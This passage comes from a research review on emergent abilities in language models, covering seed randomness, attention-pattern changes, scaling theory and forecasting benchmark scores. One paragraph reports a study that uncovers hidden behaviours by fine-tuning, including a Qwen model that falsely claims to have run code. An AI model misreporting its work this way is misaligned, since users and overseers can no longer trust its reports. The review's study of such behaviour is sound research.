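| Share of runs that succeed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Score of a successful run | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Average score of all runs | 18.5% | 32.5% | 50.5% | 72.5% |

The average rises steadily. But a researcher who trains one model per size has about a 54% chance of seeing models fail up to some size and succeed above it, with scores such as 5%, 5%, 70% and 80%. All four runs succeed about 9% of the time, which gives a smooth climb from 50% to 80%. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model does worse than a smaller one.

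In a counting task with 250 seeds per model size, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a curve with a sudden jump and another produced a nearly straight line. Using the same seed at every size does not remove this randomness, because one seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes.

Luck in training can also make scores fall as models grow. Strict scoring cannot do this if the models improve steadily. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, average accuracy fell and then rose. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, but the share of runs that succeeded dipped, which pulled the average down. This does not explain why some wider models succeeded less often.

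The addition scores required every digit to be right, so the scoring could have caused the split by dividing one broad group of similar runs into passes and failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test sums. They chose the worst token because errors are rare and an average over all the digits would hide them. If the scoring had caused the split, the runs should have formed a single cluster on this measure, but they still formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had split.

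Training dozens of large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and gave each copy different random values in the last attention layer and the output layer. They trained each copy on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exams. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, one group still scored close to zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy did about as well as guessing or better. The loss on MMLU questions also split into groups, but the loss on the training data did not.

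This experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than the addition experiment is about addition. The copies that scored near zero had not learned to reply with one of the four options, so the split largely reflected whether a copy had learned the answer format. The original model had also already learned the task, so the copies were relearning it.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can bark will run" should become "Will the dog that can bark run?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule and this one. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, the scores of three-layer models formed one cluster at around 70%. Six-layer models were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some applied the wrong rule every time and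 scored 0%.

The sharp-gain claim is right that some abilities need a minimum model size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds. Whatever the seed, none of the one-layer counting models could count beyond the lengths in their training data, although they were nearly perfect within those lengths. In the addition task, the first successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers.

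### Finding the moment of change

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within individual training runs. They used Pythia, a suite of open models with 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each model. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

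In the main test, the prompt gives a string of tokens and then repeats it without the last token, which the model has to supply. The researchers counted the ability as present if the model gave the right token the highest probability. If the final checkpoint failed, the ability had never appeared. If it passed, they tested a checkpoint from the middle of training, then searched the earlier half if that one passed and the later half if it failed. Repeating this let them find the first success in about eight tests instead of 154. The method works only if a model does not lose the ability again, and they checked that this was the case. They dated the ability to halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

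All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. The point in training when models learned varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average. This may explain why the share of successful runs rises with size, because more of the larger models have already learned to copy the string when training stops at a fixed point.

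The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. This is weaker evidence of a sudden change than it appears, because checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for most of training, and the change could have been gradual within that gap. Probability can also rise steeply while loss falls steadily. Cutting the loss on a token from 7 to 5 raises its probability only from 0.1% to 0.7%, while cutting the loss from 2 to 0 raises the probability from 14% to 100%.

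The better evidence comes from an intervention. Baherwani and colleagues ran the first successful checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran the preceding checkpoint, which still failed, on the same prompt, but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one. Everything else in the older checkpoint stayed the same, including the information each head would pass on from the tokens it attended to. After trying each head in turn, they selected the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the right token and replaced those patterns together.

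Replacing the older checkpoint's attention patterns recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer patterns had less effect, so the ability depended on several heads. Two of these heads had spread their attention almost evenly in the older checkpoint. In the newer checkpoint, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model needed to copy. The older checkpoint could evidently use the right information once its heads were directed to it.

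The researchers obtained similar results on three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out who receives something. In the last task, a sentence about Mary and John stops just before naming the person John gives something to, and the model should supply "Mary". One of the selected heads gave "John" significant weight before the jump, but put most of its weight on "Mary" afterwards.

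In all of these tasks, finding the right place in the prompt is a large part of finding the answer, so copying an attention pattern helps the older checkpoint a great deal. The result may not apply to abilities that require more calculation once the model has the relevant information. Each test also used a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried different strings, the same 410-million-parameter model learned to copy them at different times. The sets of 16 heads for two strings overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, so copying strings relied partly on shared heads.

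### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. The model is given 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each new bit is the parity of three of the original bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The three positions that determine each new bit stay the same throughout training, and the model has to learn which they are. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the parity of all three is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

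The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. In one case, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to focus on the correct positions as the loss fell. Models with different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

They then trained models with an added push towards the correct positions in every head. These models learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, which shows that finding the positions had caused the delay. The difficulty also grew with the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8. With 32 input bits, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16, and in 10,000 steps the models learned almost nothing except patterns that used one bit or all of them. More heads helped, possibly because each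 one searches separately.

Longer inputs delayed learning even when the pattern was simple. In another artificial task, the model only had to attend to a few neighbouring cells, but with 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar relationship for a simplified transformer: the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length.

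### Earlier evidence from induction heads and grammar

One of the first detailed accounts of a sudden change inside language models involved the induction head, a kind of attention head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, then when A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. In small models this takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with information about the one before it, and the second uses those marks to find the token that followed A.

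Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. To measure how much the models learned from a prompt, they compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4, where it stayed. At that level, the models gave the later token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the earlier one. Induction heads formed during the same increase, and the total loss showed a visible bump. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

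The researchers then altered the design so that a single head could combine each token with the one before it. One-layer models now made the jump too, and deeper ones made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of their learning from the prompt. Olsson and colleagues did not run this removal experiment on their largest models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for them. They acknowledge that both changes might have a common cause in those models, such as the network learning to combine its layers.

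*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports two jumps in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. First, some heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both jumps still appeared under continuous measures.

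To test whether the first change was necessary for the second, Chen and colleagues added a penalty during training for attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur. After 100,000 steps, these models chose the grammatical sentence in 67% of pairs, compared with 74% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. Attention to related words was therefore needed for the jump, but models could learn some grammar without it. When the researchers instead rewarded this attention, models scored 74% on grammar, the same as ordinary models, and were worse at filling in missing words.

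### How abrupt skills can add up to smooth loss

If models learn skills abruptly, their total loss might be expected to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it need not. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently useful skills first, and that usefulness follows a power law. The share of tokens that benefit from skill number *k* is then proportional to

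1/*k*^(1+*α*)

where *α* is a positive constant. If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens it helps with, then after the first *n* skills the avoidable loss that remains is roughly proportional to

1/*n*^*α*

This is a smooth power law, even though each skill arrives all at once. If *α* is 0.4, the hundredth skill helps with only about 1/630 as many tokens as the first, so its arrival barely changes the total. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to model size, which also gives a power law in size.

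Michaud and colleagues trained a network on 500 parity tasks, some much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then fell sharply, but the falls came at different times, so the total loss decreased smoothly. Induction heads do leave a bump in a language model's total loss when they form, which fits this account because repetition is so common in text that learning to use it visibly affects the total.

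The evidence from real language models is less clear. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Either predicting those tokens takes many separate skills, or the learning is gradual. The loss curves can't show which, because enough small steps look like a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that some of the sharp falls may be noise from the choice of random seed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

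Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes hidden by a smooth loss curve. Their method divides each change in loss among different directions of movement in the model's parameters, then groups the tokens whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction. They tried it on a 9-million-parameter model that was learning three-digit addition. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the tokens that involved a carry, which made up at most about 51% of any group. With the new method, they made up 97% of the best group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found sudden changes for particular grammatical constructions while the ordinary loss stayed smooth.

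These results show that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt learning, but not that all learning is abrupt. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones.

### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in the Pythia experiments has 410 million parameters, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 900 times as many. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The effect of size varies even among simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier on average, whereas *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads form independently of model size.

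Many important abilities of frontier models, such as writing software, combine a large number of skills. According to the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a model improves sharply at a task that depends on one skill or on several it learns at about the same time, and gradually at a task whose skills it learns at widely different times. A sudden gain in copying a string therefore does not imply a sudden gain in programming.

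The effect of the random seed is harder to study at frontier scale because training even one model is so expensive. If an ability is close to the limit of what models of a certain size can learn, a second run with a different seed might learn it when the first does not. When models are almost certain to learn the ability, as the larger Pythia models were with copying, the seed affects when it appears more than whether it does.

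*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if a dangerous ability can appear with a little more training, tests of a partly trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Internal measurements might give earlier warning, but the review notes that internal and behavioural changes may not happen at the same time. In BERT, the change in attention came first, so someone monitoring the heads could have seen it before the improvement in grammar. In the Pythia runs, the new attention patterns and the new ability appeared between the same two checkpoints.

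## Whether smaller models lack the ability

A model that scores 25% on four-option chemistry questions does no better than guessing, but it may still know some chemistry and fail to express it, for instance because it always picks option A. Or its training text may have contained few exam questions, while another model of the same size was trained on many. The sharp-gain claim assumes that small models lack the knowledge or skill itself, and that they lack it because they are small.

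Using larger test sets, researchers have found that small models get some sums right, but very unreliably. This approach is less useful for multiple-choice exams, where guessing also earns points, so researchers have changed the prompts or given small models extra training to see whether the ability appears.

### Models that depend on examples

Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that most claimed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which few-shot prompting relies on, combined with memory and knowledge of language. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's experiments covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language.

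Models fine-tuned to follow instructions can solve a range of tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues also attribute this to in-context learning. In about 1,000 experiments, they found a significant overlap between the tasks these models solved without examples and those that models could solve from examples. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) adopt this explanation in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, though Tayyar Madabushi also co-wrote the paper by Lu and colleagues. They suggest that instruction training lets a written request serve the same purpose as examples do for other models. The overlap is weak evidence for this, since easy tasks would fall into both groups whatever the mechanism.

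Berti and colleagues object that the models are now dated, and point to much higher scores from later ones, such as 96.4% on GSM8K for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those scores limit any general conclusion about what language models can do, but they are less relevant to whether a small model from 2023 lacked a skill or only needed examples.

A more serious gap in the argument is that it does not explain why in-context learning improves with scale, or why a particular task becomes solvable at a particular size. Bonial and colleagues say that in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until it can handle a given task. If so, small models still lack the ability to use the examples, and the account has replaced many emergent abilities with one.

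Small models can use a prompt in a basic way, since induction heads form even in networks with two layers. More abstract patterns may need other mechanisms. Berti and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues on rules such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. In models that handle these rules well, some attention heads convert words into abstract symbols, others continue the pattern in symbols, and a third group converts the result back into a word. Yang and colleagues found these heads in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust heads for converting words into symbols and did poorly on the task. This is good evidence that the GPT-2 models lacked the skill, but weaker evidence that size was the reason, because the largest GPT-2 is not much smaller than the smallest model that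 succeeded and is several years older.

A model can also lose the ability to use its prompt while keeping its other knowledge. In another study that Berti and colleagues review, Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text. One version saw only the new language, and the other also saw 20% English. The two versions eventually predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their multiple-choice scores differed by up to seven points. Elhady and colleagues then tested simple tasks that the model had to work out from examples alone, such as finding the largest number in a list. The version without English lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 training steps, while the other kept more than 94% of it. The low multiple-choice scores were therefore a poor measure of how much Basque the model had learned.

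### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested whether differences in training on the test task could explain why some models score at chance. They compared 56 pre-trained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

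By then, developers had begun to include practice for such tests in pre-training. Qwen 1.5, for example, trained partly on instruction data. This differs from contamination, because a model can practise answering multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the test.

The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before the test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The Pythia models had all scored at chance before the practice, but afterwards their scores rose with compute much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

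Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then took the older models and measured how the point of take-off on MMLU moved during fine-tuning:

| Practice examples | Pre-training compute at take-off (FLOPs) | Fit of a straight line (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy is explained by a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute. With 64,000 examples, take-off required about 1/23 as much compute as with none. In the Pythia family, that is roughly the difference between the models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. The paper reports a similar shift for GSM8K.

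Take-off is the point where the fitted line rises above 25%, which is chance, so a model with 410 million parameters is only about to start improving on MMLU. By this fit, smaller Pythia models remain at chance even after the practice, so they may really lack the ability.

Rescoring with the Brier score did not remove the sharp gain on MMLU, but changing the question format to a cloze test made accuracy rise more smoothly with compute. In the usual format, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In a cloze test, the prompt contains only the question, and a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Newer models were about 7 points ahead of older ones in the usual format, but less than 1 point ahead in the cloze format.

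On two other tests, changing the question format created a gap between old and new models. In the standard cloze format, neither ARC (grade-school science) nor HellaSwag (common sense) showed a significant gap. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, newer models led by about 12 and 11 points. Newer models had therefore become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more. Memorising the test questions is unlikely to explain the gaps, since it should have helped in both formats.

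However, the multiple-choice format cannot be the only obstacle, because the models trained by Du and colleagues improved on RACE, another multiple-choice exam, while still at chance on MMLU.

### Moving the point of take-off

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same kind of shift to make forecasts. They studied checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model's checkpoints scored at or near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical), while the two larger models rose above chance on all four by the end of training.

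After fine-tuning on questions like those in a test, models began to improve sharply on it at a higher pre-training loss, which means that weaker models could now do the task. With more fine-tuning data, the improvement began at an even higher loss. The shift was the same for models of different sizes that had the same pre-training loss.

To turn this into a forecast, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model's checkpoints on different amounts of data. They modelled the loss at take-off as

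*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)ᵃ + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *a* and *C* are constants that they fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. In effect, they treated a prompt with five examples as a fine-tuning run on five examples. On all four tests, the predicted loss at take-off was within 0.1 of the true value.

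Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead their method worked. They could forecast take-off from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the earliest successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which even Llama 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would take off at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this.

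Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without improving its skill. A model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% of the test right without doing any mathematics. Snell and colleagues allowed for such gains by letting the flat part of the curve rise after fine-tuning.

They also tried to move the point of take-off without changing the models' parameters. Using five examples in the MMLU prompt instead of none made no meaningful difference. A trained prefix, a short series of vectors that they optimised and placed before the prompt, didn't move it either, although it helped models that were already past take-off. But a very restricted kind of fine-tuning worked about as well as full fine-tuning. It changes each of the model's matrices only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that means training 8,000 numbers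 instead of 16 million.

The small change needed suggests that most of the skill was already present, but the failure of the prompts suggests that the model could not yet perform the task at all. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up a change that further pre-training would have caused.

### Newer small models and older large ones

If an ability required a certain number of parameters, newer small models should not match older large ones. In the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B with about one-ninth as many parameters. But Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, so the two models used similar amounts of compute. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a parameter threshold than against a compute threshold.

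Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 2 13B on puzzles that require linking facts from different documents. A model might have to infer a password by combining a relative's name from one document with a birth year from another. Llama 3 8B solved 5 of 15 puzzles and Llama 2 13B solved 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When three copies of the same model divided the work, each with a separate role, the scores were 12 and 3, a much clearer difference. Llama 2 13B found 82% of the relevant facts and Llama 3 8B found 92%, so most of the older model's difficulty was in combining them.

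Llama 3 8B also used between four and five times as much training compute as Llama 2 13B, so better data may not be the main reason for its stronger performance. OpenLLaMA gives a cleaner comparison because its two versions differ only in their training text. Snell and colleagues found that version 2 began improving earlier on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even when they compared the versions at equal loss on a separate collection of web text. The point where an ability appears therefore depends partly on the training text.

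A small model may also be able to hold an ability it would not acquire by itself. Berti and colleagues describe work by Ma and colleagues (2026), who compressed Llama 2 7B until it took up about as much memory as Llama 3.2 1B. The compressed model scored 55% on ARC's harder questions, compared with 45% for Llama 3.2 1B. Although the compressed model is small in storage, it needed the full 7 billion parameters during training.

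Better data cannot always make up for size. Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text, found that below a certain share of biographies a model memorised almost none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times. As Berti and colleagues explain, a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its loss most, and in a small model rare facts lose out to common patterns. The frequency at which a model of size *M* begins to learn a fact is proportional to

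1/*M*^(*α*+1)

where *α* describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with size. If *α* were 0.3, a model ten times larger could learn facts that appear about 20 times less often. Here the small model has seen the material and still lacks the knowledge, as the sharp-gain claim requires.

### Revealing a skill or creating one

A small model that passes a test after fine-tuning may have learned the skill during fine-tuning. That would weaken the evidence from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and from Snell and colleagues that the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making a model more likely to produce behaviour it is already capable of and expanding what it can produce, and fine-tuning on examples can do either.

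The objection has less force for MMLU than for GSM8K. The cloze format produced smoother gains without extra training, so it cannot have added knowledge. After practice on questions from other multiple-choice tests, old and new models also reached similar scores on HellaSwag, for which they had mainly practised the format. The GSM8K practice material contained about 200 million tokens of mathematical reasoning, enough to teach methods as well as a format. The shift in the point where GSM8K scores take off is therefore much weaker evidence that small models already had the skill.

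A more general way to separate the two is to measure how much a model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model does on each new training example than it will do on test questions once training is over:

excess description length = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final test loss)

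With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.5 bits. One improves after 5 examples and the other after 400. The totals are 5 × (2 − 0.5) = 7.5 bits and 400 × (2 − 0.5) = 600 bits. The two models start with the same accuracy and end with the same accuracy, but the one that needed 7.5 bits probably had most of the skill already.

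*Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out an ability a language model already has, a few bits from a single example can often be enough to reach a large share of the best possible performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after fine-tuning. Compared with these results, the thousands of examples behind the shift on MMLU seem like a lot for a skill that was already complete. However, the number of examples is only a rough guide to how much a model learned, because it may learn very little from each one.

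The distinction is also a matter of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied how quickly models learned to match medical terms to their catalogue identifiers. The models were fastest at learning pairs they already knew weakly, meaning pairs that were present in the model but that it did not reliably produce. Fine-tuning on those pairs may mostly strengthen an existing association, while the model has to learn pairs with no such association from scratch.

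Learning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison, since some tasks are easier to learn than others. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use controls, although they study behaviours rather than skills. They fine-tune a small random share of the trainable parameters and compare the result with fine-tuning all of them. In one test, they used a Qwen model that, under certain prompts, falsely claims to have run code. The controls were lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had found no prompts for. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for false claims about code and 0% for both controls. The difference disappeared when they trained too many parameters, and the model learned nothing when they trained too few.

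A similar test for mathematics would need a comparable control model known to lack the skill. Developers could build one by removing mathematical text from the pre-training data, then fine-tune both models on the same problems. If the ordinary model learned no faster than the control, fine-tuning would be creating the skill. The answer also matters for safety because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability with very little data, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. A dangerous ability that a small open model seems to lack may therefore be easy to bring out.

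## Whether the gain could have been predicted

The last of the five assumptions Krakauer and colleagues identified is that an ability appears unpredictably. "Unpredictable" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that the large model's score does not lie on a line drawn through the small models' scores, that nobody forecast the score at the time, or that no method could have forecast it.

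The sharp-gain claim requires only that a line extended from the flat part of the curve will miss the climb that follows, and this follows almost directly from the claim itself. If nobody forecast the gain at the time, that may be only because nobody tried. The claim that no method could have predicted the gain is much stronger, and a single reliable method would refute it for the ability in question. Anyone who wants early warning of a dangerous ability needs such a method before the model exists.

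### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) appeared a few months before Wei and colleagues published their definition. It said that developers could calculate how much a larger training run would reduce the loss, but that particular abilities could appear abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict from day to day than the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

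Ganguli and colleagues took examples from published results, including three-digit addition and Google models that write computer programs. When the Google models grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of programs that solved the assigned problem rose from 6% to 13%. It had barely risen over the previous hundredfold increase in parameters. These curves look surprising, but a serious forecast that failed would be stronger evidence that the gains were unpredictable.

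They also pointed out that a model accepts any input, so its developers may not learn of an ability until someone happens to try the right prompt. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Better extrapolation would not help with such surprises, because a forecaster first has to choose something to measure.

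### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful forecast. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. For the programming problems, OpenAI assumed that

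average of −ln(pass rate) = *a*/*C*ᵏ

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *k* are positive constants fitted to the small models. This is the same kind of curve that a power law in the loss implies for exact-match scores, so a forecaster who plots the logarithm can follow it from very low pass rates.

The pass rates cannot be zero, however, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every small model sometimes solved. The forecast therefore shows that researchers can extrapolate from low scores, but not that they can extrapolate when small models never succeed. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict.

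Rogers and Luccioni object instead to Wei's comparison between problems on which researchers could extrapolate from models 1,000 times smaller and problems on which they could not predict the gain even from a model half the size. They reply that the first case was OpenAI's forecast, for which the developers knew the test in advance and had optimised their training for predictable scaling, while the second was BIG-Bench, where nobody had planned a forecast. They are right that the comparison is unfair, so it can't show that some abilities are inherently less predictable than others. But the objection does not undermine OpenAI's forecast, since any forecast needs a target. With similar preparation, some of the BIG-Bench gains might have been predictable too.

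Later researchers applied a similar formula to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant, *E*, for errors that no amount of compute removes:

−ln(pass rate) = *E* + *a*/*C*ᵏ

The pass rate then approaches e⁻ᴱ instead of 100%. If *E* is 0.1, the ceiling is about 90%. The researchers got a closer fit by replacing compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, so two runs with the same compute can have different pass rates depending on how developers divide it between the two.

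At least one outsider also made predictions about GPT-4 before its release. In February 2023, this forecaster used published scaling laws to estimate the model's loss, and assumed that scores on tests such as MMLU rise linearly as loss falls. In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster judged the predictions of the loss and of some abilities to be fairly accurate. This is a self-assessment, and the largest models were already well above chance on MMLU by 2023. A trend is much easier to extend at that stage than when scores are just starting to rise.

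### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation of a multiple-choice score across five model families and twelve benchmarks to find where predictability breaks down. The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, converts it to a probability, and divides that by the total probability of the listed options. The model earns a point if the correct option has the largest share.

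At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute. For about 90% of the harder ARC science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. That figure fell to about 40% once they compared the correct answer with the other options, and it fell further when they converted the shares into points. Using the Brier score did not restore the relationship.

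Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model earns the point. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it doesn't earn the point. A forecaster therefore needs to know how all four probabilities will change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

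Adding more questions does not average out the problem. Two models could both give the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on every question, yet one could score 100% and the other zero, depending on how they divide the remaining 0.6 among the wrong answers. This explains why loss can fall smoothly while the test score changes erratically, but only for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured correlations for individual questions, which do not show how far off a forecast for a whole test would be.

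Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at whole tests. They took results for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether scores followed a simple curve such as

score = *a*·e^(*cx*) + *b*

where *x* is the loss on a fixed collection of text and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose in a steep S-curve. Only the last pattern resembles the sharp-gain claim, so much of the difficulty in forecasting test scores has nothing to do with sudden gains.

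The 39% also depends on how researchers set up the tests. Gadre and colleagues used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer choices, and scores changed direction in their data but followed a clean curve in another study. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and suggest better techniques may overcome the problem.

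Tuning small models better may improve predictions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters under many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose before training. With only four combinations per size, they could see no scaling law for the loss. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Within the search, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

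Some apparent failures of scaling laws may therefore come from badly tuned small models. But this experiment concerned loss, and predicting test scores requires another step. Lourie and colleagues note that even if models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, those abilities can be hard to know in advance. An accurate forecast of loss is not enough to predict the loss at which a new ability will appear.

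### Forecasting with hints

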